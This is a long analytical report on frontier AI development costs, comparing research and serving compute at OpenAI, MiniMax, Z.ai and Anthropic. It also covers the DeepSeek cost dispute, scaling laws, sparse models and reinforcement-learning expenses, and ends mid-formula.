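The $5 billion is partly an assumption. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and a further $1 billion for research compute, a cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it estimated that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion, and final runs would make up 8% of it. The figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so those for the last quarter of the year are projections.

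Final runs come to about $480 million, most of it for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had to guess the compute for OpenAI's other models, using ranges of 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 1% to 30% of the base model's compute for reasoning models such as o1. The estimate for GPT-4.5 affects the total more, but even if that model cost $1.2 billion, the extreme upper end of its range, final runs would have taken only about a quarter of the budget.

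The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai are more certain because they come from the companies' listing documents. MiniMax's $141 million covers October 2024 to September 2025, and Z.ai's $216 million covers July 2024 to June 2025. Denain and Wu put final runs at 22.6% of MiniMax's total and 12.3% of Z.ai's, but Z.ai's true share is probably lower because its total omits the hardware it owns.

The MiniMax figures contain an unexplained conflict. Another Epoch AI page, also citing the listing documents, gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone, which is more than the $141 million given for the full year. Either one figure is wrong or the two define research compute differently. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax spent more than $141 million over the full year, and the share of final runs was below 22.6%.

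Denain and Wu match each year of spending with the models released in a year that starts and ends three months later, because companies pay for training some months before they release a model. This lag makes a large difference for Z.ai, which spent $183 million of its $216 million in the last six months of the spending period. Z.ai released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, just after that period ended, so most of the model's training cost must have fallen within the period. Without the lag, the comparison would leave out GLM-4.5, which cost about $11 million to pre-train at the midpoints of Denain and Wu's ranges for utilisation and price. That is two-fifths of their estimate of Z.ai's spending on final runs.

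MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on the video generator Hailuo 02, which makes up about 40% of the company's estimated total for final runs in 2025. Denain and Wu consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of revenue. Without the Hailuo family, final runs fall to 12.2% of research compute (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%), close to the shares at OpenAI and Z.ai.

The 12.2% figure is too low for MiniMax's other models, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its experiments in the total. If Hailuo also took 32.7% of the research budget, the final-run share for the other models would be about 18%. The estimates could be off by roughly a factor of two in either direction, so the three companies' shares may not really differ. There is much stronger evidence that final runs take less than half of the money.

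Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Experiments use chips less fully, because jobs fail, engineers stop to debug and hardware sits idle between runs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for 17.5% of its research FLOP, compared with 9.6% of the spending. Reinforcement learning narrows this gap, because it is part of a final run but also leaves much of a chip's computing power unused.

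### Research and serving at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for its planned stock-market listing, gives a rare view of a leading developer's costs. It lists $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That figure covers both developing models and running them for customers.

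Press coverage of the filing gives a rough way to separate the two. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving tokens to customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the same six months. The article also gives a figure of $9.7 billion, which is probably the whole research and development budget, including salaries. It describes this figure as computing and infrastructure costs for research and development, but that cannot be right because it is more than Anthropic's entire compute expense.

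Subtracting the cost of serving from total compute spending gives a better estimate. If nearly all of the $2.4 billion was for compute, serving took about 27% of the $8.945 billion, which leaves $6.5 billion for everything else. Palazzolo reports an 85% margin in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, which is consistent with a cost of $2.4 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. The $6.5 billion may not all be research, since it could include running Claude for free users or for Anthropic's own staff.

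The table compares this estimate with Epoch AI's figures for the other companies. The final-run shares for MiniMax and Z.ai cover the slightly different twelve-month periods described above.

| Company and period | Research compute | Final runs' share of research compute | Serving | Research as share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | 22.6% | $38 million | 79% |
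| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | 12.3% | $9 million | 95% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | – | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | About $6.5 billion | – | $2.4 billion | 73% |

Anthropic's 2025 figures come from press reports published before its IPO filing. They total $6.8 billion, 7% less than the filing's $7.33 billion, as reported in Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. The apparent rise in Anthropic's research share, from 60% to 73%, may be partly due to the different methods used for the two rows.

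All four companies spent more on research than on serving. The gap is widest at Z.ai, which had only $27 million of revenue in the half-year and so few customers to serve. OpenAI's serving cost leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Final runs took about 7% of OpenAI's total computing in 2024, based on the figures in the table.

The published figures don't show how much Anthropic spent on final runs. If the share was between OpenAI's 9.6% and MiniMax's 22.6%, those runs cost $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion in the first half of 2026.

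Outsiders also can't tell how much Anthropic paid for idle chips. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that the filing omits the number of tokens served, the cost per token and the share of contracted computing capacity in use. Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Under its cloud contracts, it has recorded the expense when the capacity became available, whether or not it used the chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing at well above its long-term prices. It would have had little reason to do that if it had many spare chips, so idle capacity was probably not a large problem that quarter.

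### Hardware, staff and energy

Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the cost, research and engineering staff 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. The staff figure includes pay in company shares. Without those shares, staff made up about a fifth to a third of the total.

The staff estimates start from the list of contributors to each model. For every model except Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues assumed a typical contributor spent 20% of their working time on the project, within a range of 5% to 80%. They put median pay at $330,000 a year. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, 49%, partly because Google credited 941 people, compared with 284 for GPT-4. Google also kept its hardware cost low by using its own chips, so Cottier and colleagues think that share is unusual.

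Experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning probably bring a project's total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Including them raises GPT-4's estimated hardware cost from about $40 million for the final run to $90 million for the whole project.

A factor of 1.2 to 4 implies that the final run accounts for between 25% and 83% of a model's compute, far more than the 9.6% that Epoch AI found at OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because Cottier and colleagues count only work on the model in question, while OpenAI's total also includes research on other products and on ideas for later models. Their factor may also be too low for a model developed in 2026, because it relies on evidence from GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's general computing infrastructure, all from before developers began training reasoning models.

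The accounts of the two Chinese companies give a rough check on the staff share. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, a quarter of its combined spending on staff and research compute. Z.ai's share was 28% in the first half of 2025. Both shares are slightly below Cottier and colleagues' range, even though the figures include employees who do no research. One likely reason is that the companies rent most of their computing, which costs more than the amortised hardware in the earlier estimates.

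### The dispute over DeepSeek's $6 million

The DeepSeek-V3 report states that its $5.576 million figure covers "only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments. In an ablation experiment, engineers change or remove one part of a design to measure its effect.

Much of the public discussion in January 2025 left out spending beyond the final run. DeepSeek's popularity had soared, and headlines put the cost of building its model at $6 million. Patel and colleagues write that many people concluded DeepSeek was so efficient that the industry no longer needed more computing power and had already built too much.

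Patel and colleagues called the $6 million figure wrong, comparing it to quoting the price of one component as the cost of a whole product. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and believed it had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. In the same article, they put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. The $500 million figure may cover only the chips, since 20,000 chips at $28,000 each would cost $560 million, or $1.1 billion with servers and networking.

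DeepSeek's figure is credible as the price of the final run because it fits the published GPU-hours and FLOP count. It is also a reasonable guide to what the run would cost another team that already had the recipe and could rent suitable chips. It is far below the cost of developing V3, but DeepSeek never claimed that it covered development.

The $500 million is a better guide to what a company needs before it can produce a model like V3, but it greatly overstates the cost of V3. DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two use them for trading, serving customers and research. V3's final run used 1.6% of the GPU-hours that 20,000 chips provide in a year. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left the compute for its R1 reasoning model out of the R1 paper because the amount would reveal a larger stock of chips. DeepSeek later reported that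 R1's reinforcement learning cost $0.29 million, which gives that suspicion little support.

All the computing for V3's development probably cost tens of millions of dollars. Interconnects guesses that pre-training experiments used two to four times the compute of the reported run, which would add $11 million to $22 million. Dividing the reported run's $5.6 million cost by the final-run shares at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI gives totals of $25 million, $45 million and $58 million. These estimates exclude salaries, and they are crude because the shares come from companies that were developing several models at once.

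### What legal compute thresholds count

Some laws use training compute, measured in operations rather than money, to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An explanatory passage in the Act counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data toward that total. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Its definition does not mention synthetic data. Both counts exclude most of the spending beyond the final run, including experiments on separate small models, abandoned projects, salaries, purchased data and idle chips. What they include can still matter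 for a model near a threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so a small amount of post-training or synthetic data generation would put it over the EU's threshold.

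## What does more pre-training compute buy?

More pre-training compute lowers a model's prediction error along a smooth curve, and each further reduction of the same size takes more compute than the last. Under the standard formula, a thousandfold increase in compute removes 65% to 71% of the error that training can remove. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the same increase raises a model's score by about the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both results assume the training method stays the same, and both come from models trained with far less compute than the largest models of 2026 probably used.

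### The scaling law

Developers measure prediction error as loss, averaged over the tokens in a test text. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss of a run nobody has done yet. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the results:

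L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

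A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text, since C = 6ND. At the best split, moving a little compute from text to parameters lowers one penalty exactly as much as it raises the other. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives that condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The two penalties therefore keep the same ratio at every budget. Combining the condition with C = 6ND shows how size and text should grow (∝ means "is proportional to"):

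N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Putting these back into the two penalties gives the same power of compute both times, so their sum follows it too:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

L − E is the reducible loss, the part that more training can remove.

When α and β are nearly equal, both exponents in the middle formula are close to one half, so a developer with 100 times the compute should use a model ten times larger and ten times as much text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same result and notes that the best ratio of tokens to parameters then hardly changes with the budget. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had instead advised that a developer with ten times the compute use a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an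 earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher.

### A thousandfold increase

The formula has held up, but its published constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data from 240 of the original runs by reading the positions and colours of the dots in a chart, and found that the published constants fitted those runs badly. This was partly because rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data penalty, by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, and partly because the fitting software had stopped before reaching the best fit. The published constants also implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit gives about 20, which matches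 Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and the ratio they used to train Chinchilla.

| | Original fit, 2022 | Corrected fit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| α, β | 0.34, 0.28 | 0.3478, 0.3658 |
| αβ/(α+β) | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss left after 10 times the compute | 70% | 66% |
| Reducible loss left after 1,000 times the compute | 35% | 29% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 91 times | 49 times |

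At DeepSeek-V3's cost per FLOP, $5 million buys about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and $5 billion about 3 × 10^27. With the corrected constants, the best model for the budget grows from 168 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens to 5.8 trillion parameters trained on 86 trillion tokens. The reducible loss falls from 0.117 to 0.034, but the total loss falls only about 4%, from 1.93 to 1.85, because most of it is the irreducible loss, E.

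These figures come from extrapolating the formula a long way. The experiments in which Hoffmann and colleagues compared models at fixed budgets stopped at 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a millionth of the larger budget. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that when the formula is used to predict larger runs from smaller ones, its errors grow with the gap in compute. The formula's constants also depend on the training text. For Gopher's budget, the original formula recommends 40 billion parameters, but *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) got 70 billion from a fit to C4, a different collection of web pages. The percentages in the table are safer to use than the absolute losses because the percentages depend only on the exponents.

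### Models that use only some of their parameters

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. DeepSeek-V3 and most of the other open-weight models discussed above are sparse, meaning each token passes through only a few of their experts. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models to find how much compute this saves. They predicted that a model trained with 10^22 FLOP and using 3.1% of its experts per token would match a dense model trained with over seven times as much compute. To check, they trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense one with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model finished with a lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores.

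By the corrected exponent, seven times the compute lowers the reducible loss by 29%, so sparsity helps substantially. But it may not change how much the next thousandfold increase in compute helps. If experts only improve the constants A and B, a sparse model starts from a lower loss but improves at the same rate as a dense one. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) works out theoretically when this should happen. Tian and colleagues' measurements suggest that sparse models improve slightly faster than dense ones, because the saving from sparsity grew with the compute budget, but their largest models had 28 billion parameters, compared with V3's 671 billion.

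How sparse a model should be depends on whether the developer has a fixed number of FLOP or a fixed amount of time on a cluster. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, held FLOP fixed and found that loss kept falling as models became sparser, up to the limit of their data, where 98.5% of parameters were unused for any given token. On real machines, the sparsest models ran too slowly to finish their planned training. With 32 Nvidia B200 chips for five days, the practical limit was 96% sparsity, and the best model for that hardware had a loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one.

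*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) puts the best active share for a model of V3's total size at 22%, well above the 5.5% that V3 uses. But that calculation holds the total number of parameters fixed and doesn't count the extra compute that a larger active share requires. The 22% figure is therefore more relevant to a developer short of memory, while one short of compute should make the model sparser, as DeepSeek did.

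### Why loss doesn't predict which tasks become possible

Loss is an average over every token in a text, including many that are easy to guess. A model can therefore get much better at predicting the few tokens that determine whether a proof works while its average loss barely changes.

Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple model in which a task has n steps, each step fails with probability ε, and one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of success is (1 − ε)^n, so the longest task that succeeds half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, or 69 steps at a 1% error rate. If the error rate fell to 29% of its original value, in line with the reducible loss after a thousandfold increase in compute, that length would rise to 239 steps. Success on a 100-step task would rise from 37% to 75%, and on a 1,000-step task from almost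 zero to about 5%.

The example shows how a smooth improvement can look like a sudden new ability, but it can't be used as a forecast, because the scaling law doesn't link the loss to the error rate on a particular task, and a model that detects its mistakes can recover from them.

OpenAI's own records show the same difficulty. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's pre-training loss over several generations of models. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.) OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. OpenAI could identify that level only by looking at what its models did when they reached it.

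Training after pre-training also affects capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. In figures that The Rupture Brief takes from the same article, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 share a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's capability index.

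### Training compute and measured capability

Researchers can compare compute directly with capability instead of with loss. Larger models usually also have newer methods and better data, so a simple plot of capability against compute overstates the effect of compute. The two most useful studies avoid this problem by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, which share a training recipe.

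*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark gets a difficulty number. When the two are equal, the model's predicted score on the benchmark is 50%. Three model families had enough data to estimate the effect of compute within a family. These were Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. Capability rose by an average of 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of training compute rose by one, so a thousandfold increase in compute would add 0.168 × 6.9, or about 1.2 units. For comparison, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap of 1.05. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year from all causes, so a thousandfold increase in compute with an unchanged recipe would equal about two years of progress.

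How much a benchmark score rises depends on the model's starting score. On WinoGrande, whose steepness is typical for this scale, an extra 1.16 units would raise a score of 50% to 76%, but a score of 5% only to 14%. The 1.16 figure is a rough estimate. The slope was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, so the gain from a thousandfold increase in compute could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.4 units, and twelve models from one company may not represent the industry.

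Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure that is easier to interpret, called the time horizon. The research organisation METR times professional engineers on software tasks, and a model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. GPT-4's horizon is four minutes on a set of 228 tasks described in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the method.

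Whitfill and colleagues compared compute with time horizon in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 90.6% of the variation within groups, and 94.9% after an adjustment for models that had not split their compute well between model size and training text. Horizon grew as compute to the power 0.454. At that rate, ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and a thousand times the compute makes it 23 times as long, which would turn four minutes into about an hour and a half.

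That close fit warrants caution because most of the horizons are estimates from benchmark scores, and the team measured the Llama models directly but less carefully than METR normally does. The curve also levels off somewhat at the top. A version that allows for this fits better, explaining 97.2% of the variation, and implies that each further increase in compute lengthens the horizon less than the one before.

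Ho and colleagues also worked out how their scale relates to METR's horizons, so the two studies can be compared. By that conversion, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the horizon about 72 times longer with the average slope, and 21 times longer with the slope for Llama 3.1 alone. The figure of 21 is close to Whitfill and colleagues' 23, partly because both draw on Llama 3.1. A 20- to 70-fold increase in horizon length is a reasonable summary, as long as the trend continues at larger compute budgets.

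The increase is also much larger than in the step-by-step example, where tasks became about 3.5 times longer. Either errors on the steps that matter fall faster than the average loss, or larger models also get better at recovering from mistakes.

These slopes apply to one recipe at different sizes, so they are a poor guide to comparing rival companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that the best models are not always those with the most training compute, and describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as inefficient for their size. Efficiency can differ by a large factor between recipes. The developer's paper for *InfiX-V1* (2026) fitted benchmark error against pre-training compute across open models and found that its own base model had about eight times the capability per unit of compute of the next best.

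### Did pre-training stop paying off?

In late 2024, press reports of disappointing results from new, larger models led many people to conclude that scaling up pre-training was no longer worthwhile. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this, because it scored below the reasoning model o1 even though it probably cost several times as much to train as GPT-4.

GPT-4.5 did about as well as its compute would predict. Ho and colleagues score it at 2.09 and GPT-4o at 1.77, a gain of 0.32 units. The slope of 0.168 predicts a gain of 0.26 to 0.53 if GPT-4o took between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the range Epoch AI assumed, and GPT-4.5 took 2.3 × 10^26, as its estimated hardware suggests. This is only a rough check because the compute figures are so uncertain. But a larger pre-training run looked like a poor choice by comparison with the step from GPT-4o to o1, which gained 0.51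 units with no improvement in pre-training loss. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth rate of Epoch's capabilities index nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. An outsider could have concluded from this that pre-training no longer mattered.

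The models of 2026 are strong evidence against that view. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published loss curves were both still falling late in the year. OpenAI also returned to pre-training with GPT-5.5, its first model since GPT-4.5 with an entirely new base. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* reports new best results in coding and computer use. Anthropic said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview generally because the increase in capabilities was so large. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum essay, argues from Anthropic's own index scores that the company made more than eight months' normal progress in two.

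The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, helps explain that jump. It fell back onto the trend from before Mythos Preview, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in the comments on *Over eight months of progress in two*. If Anthropic had found a generally better method, Opus 4.7 should also have risen above the trend. A simpler explanation is that Mythos Preview is a larger model, though it may also have had more reinforcement learning.

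Very little is known about the size of these models. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.5 produces each token as quickly as GPT-5.4, which might suggest a similar number of active parameters, but a larger model could match that speed on faster chips. Anthropic described Mythos 5, which followed in June, as the most capable model it had trained. Neither company has published parameter counts, token counts or training FLOP, so the 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP listed earlier for Mythos 5 is only an outside guess.

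If the guess about its compute is right, Mythos 5 used nearly nine times as much as Epoch AI speculatively estimates for Claude Opus 4. The slope from the Llama models would then predict a gain of 0.36 units, or about eight months of progress at the usual pace. That is close to the jump the forum essay described for Mythos Preview, but both compute figures are speculative, so the agreement could easily be luck.

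The best estimate of how much pre-training still contributes comes from open-weight models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models had equal loss. Their scores on Epoch AI's index still rose over time, at 52% of the pace of the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). This means about half of recent progress came with lower pre-training loss. Some of that half must be due to better data and methods rather than more compute, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

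The claim that pre-training had ended was therefore wrong, but pre-training compute now predicts a model's capabilities less well. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers have since added other expensive training stages that the scaling law does not cover.

### The supply of text

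Under the corrected formula, a thousandfold increase in compute requires about 29 times as much text. Sparse models need even more. Tian and colleagues found that at 10^22 FLOP, the best sparse model is trained on about 1.8 times as many tokens as the best dense one. DeepSeek trained V3 on 400 tokens per active parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. Training at V3's ratio with 3 × 10^27 FLOP would take about 450 trillion tokens, nearly 14 times the 33 trillion DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

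One response is to train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes were almost as good as new text, but that further passes eventually stopped helping. Four passes would cut the requirement to about 110 trillion unique tokens, still more than three times V4-Pro's total. Developers can also generate synthetic text, or add images, video and code.

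Another response is to put the extra compute into a larger model. Suppose a developer has 3 × 10^27 FLOP but only 15 trillion tokens, about as many as V3 was trained on, and trains a dense model on them once. By the corrected formula, the reducible loss would fall to 35% of its level at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, instead of the 29% possible with enough text. A developer with enough text could reach the same 35% with about a third of the compute. The data-limited model would also have 33 trillion parameters instead of 5.8 trillion, so it would cost nearly six times as much to run. Increasing its size further could not take the reducible loss below 27% of the starting level, because the data penalty alone is that large.

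### Smaller models, trained for longer

Most developers train a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. That ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to use the model afterwards, which is about two FLOP per active parameter for every token.

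The corrected formula shows how training a smaller model on more tokens can save compute overall. At 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the best dense model has 168 billion parameters. A model half that size can reach the same loss with 2.5 times as many tokens, which takes only 26% more training compute. After training, it uses half as much compute per token, so it makes up for the extra training compute after processing about 4.6 trillion tokens. A model a quarter of the size needs 18 times as many tokens and 4.5 times the training compute, and makes up the difference only after about 41 trillion tokens.

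A developer with many customers can therefore have good reason to spend more on training without getting a more capable model. Two models with the same training compute can also differ in loss because one developer wanted the best result and the other wanted a model that is cheap to run.

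## What does spending on reinforcement learning buy?

Reinforcement learning has produced large gains on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The published runs were cheap, at about $294,000 for DeepSeek-R1 and $535,000 for MiniMax-M1, though each started from a base model that had already cost far more. In the largest published experiments, the gains from training one model on one set of tasks level off as compute grows. A larger model, longer attempts or better tasks can raise that limit. The leading closed developers don't publish what they spend on reinforcement learning.

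### One training step

DeepSeek made two models from DeepSeek-V3's base. R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning alone, while R1, the main release, was also trained on example answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step for R1-Zero used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each, 512 in all. A program scored mathematics answers by comparing the final answer with the known one, and programming answers by running the code against tests. Answers also earned credit for following the required format.

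Some questions are harder than others, so the software compares each answer only with the others to the same question:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in right answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely, with a limit on how much the model can change in one step. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, although the attempts cost as much as any others.

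DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 reinforcement learning steps, during which the model generated about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Why producing attempts costs so much

In pre-training the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. A model writing an answer has to produce its tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before. For every token, the chips fetch the model's parameters from memory, and their arithmetic units are often idle in the meantime. Engineers generate many answers together so that each fetch can be used for all of them, but the answers finish at different times, and near the end of a batch most of the hardware may be idle while a few long ones finish.

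Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) typically used 80 Nvidia GB200 chips for the reinforcement learning runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, with 64 writing attempts and 16 adjusting the model. Learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as writing it, so the 64 chips writing attempts did only about a quarter of the arithmetic. Each did roughly a twelfth as much per hour as a chip adjusting the model.

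R1-Zero's figures imply very low utilisation. Epoch AI put the average answer at about 4,000 tokens over the whole run and 8,000 by the end. If the average was between those two lengths, the run took 6 × 10^21 to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek used 101,000 H800-hours, enough for 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP at the chips' 16-bit peak, so utilisation was about 2% to 4%, compared with 35% for V3's pre-training. A dollar therefore bought 10 to 20 times less arithmetic than in V3's pre-training.

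Before DeepSeek disclosed the details, Epoch AI assumed 128 times as many answers per step as DeepSeek used, and considered a utilisation of even 5% unrealistically low. Its estimate of the arithmetic was about a hundred times too high, but its cost estimate of $1 million was only about five times too high because it also overestimated utilisation.

Long answers probably explain part of the low utilisation. DeepSeek generated answers in rounds of 8,192, enough for 16 steps, and each round took 18 minutes on average. For most of the run, an answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long. Generating one of that length would take 11 minutes at 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers.

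Khatri and colleagues reduced the waiting with a method called PipelineRL. The chips that generate answers run continuously and switch to the updated parameters as soon as those are ready, even in the middle of an answer. The model reached about the same final performance as with the usual method, but with less compute.

### What the disclosed costs cover

| Work | Chips | Duration | GPU-hours | Cost |
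|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800s | About 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | – | – | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 H800s | About 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 512 H800s | Three weeks | About 258,000 | $534,700 |

The first three rows add up to DeepSeek's $294,000, at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Press coverage sometimes mixed up the rows. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* gives the training time as 80 hours on 512 chips, which accounts for only $82,000 of the total. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of the V3 base model and of preliminary experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips.

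MiniMax's figure of $534,700 for reinforcement learning leaves out more. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) explains that the company first trained an existing model, MiniMax-Text-01, on another 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them from mathematics, science, code and reasoning text. With 45.9 billion active parameters, that took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. At V3's cost per FLOP, it would have cost about $3.4 million, more than six times as much as the reinforcement learning. The figure also excludes a round of fine-tuning on example answers and the original training of MiniMax-Text-01. The additional training and fine-tuning were meant to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, so adding reasoning probably cost nearer $4 million.

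For about 5% of V3's cost, R1 gained a great deal on some tests and little on others:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
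| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

The largest gains came where DeepSeek had plenty of problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek attributed the weaker result in software engineering to a shortage of suitable training tasks. R1 writes much longer answers than V3, so some of the improvement comes from the extra computation R1 does each time someone uses it.

Small experiments can cost far less than either run. *PocketRL* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on a single consumer graphics card.

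### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

Khatri and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer could predict the result of a large reinforcement learning run from a small one. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and measured how often the model solved them as training went on. An S-shaped curve described the results well:

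R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)
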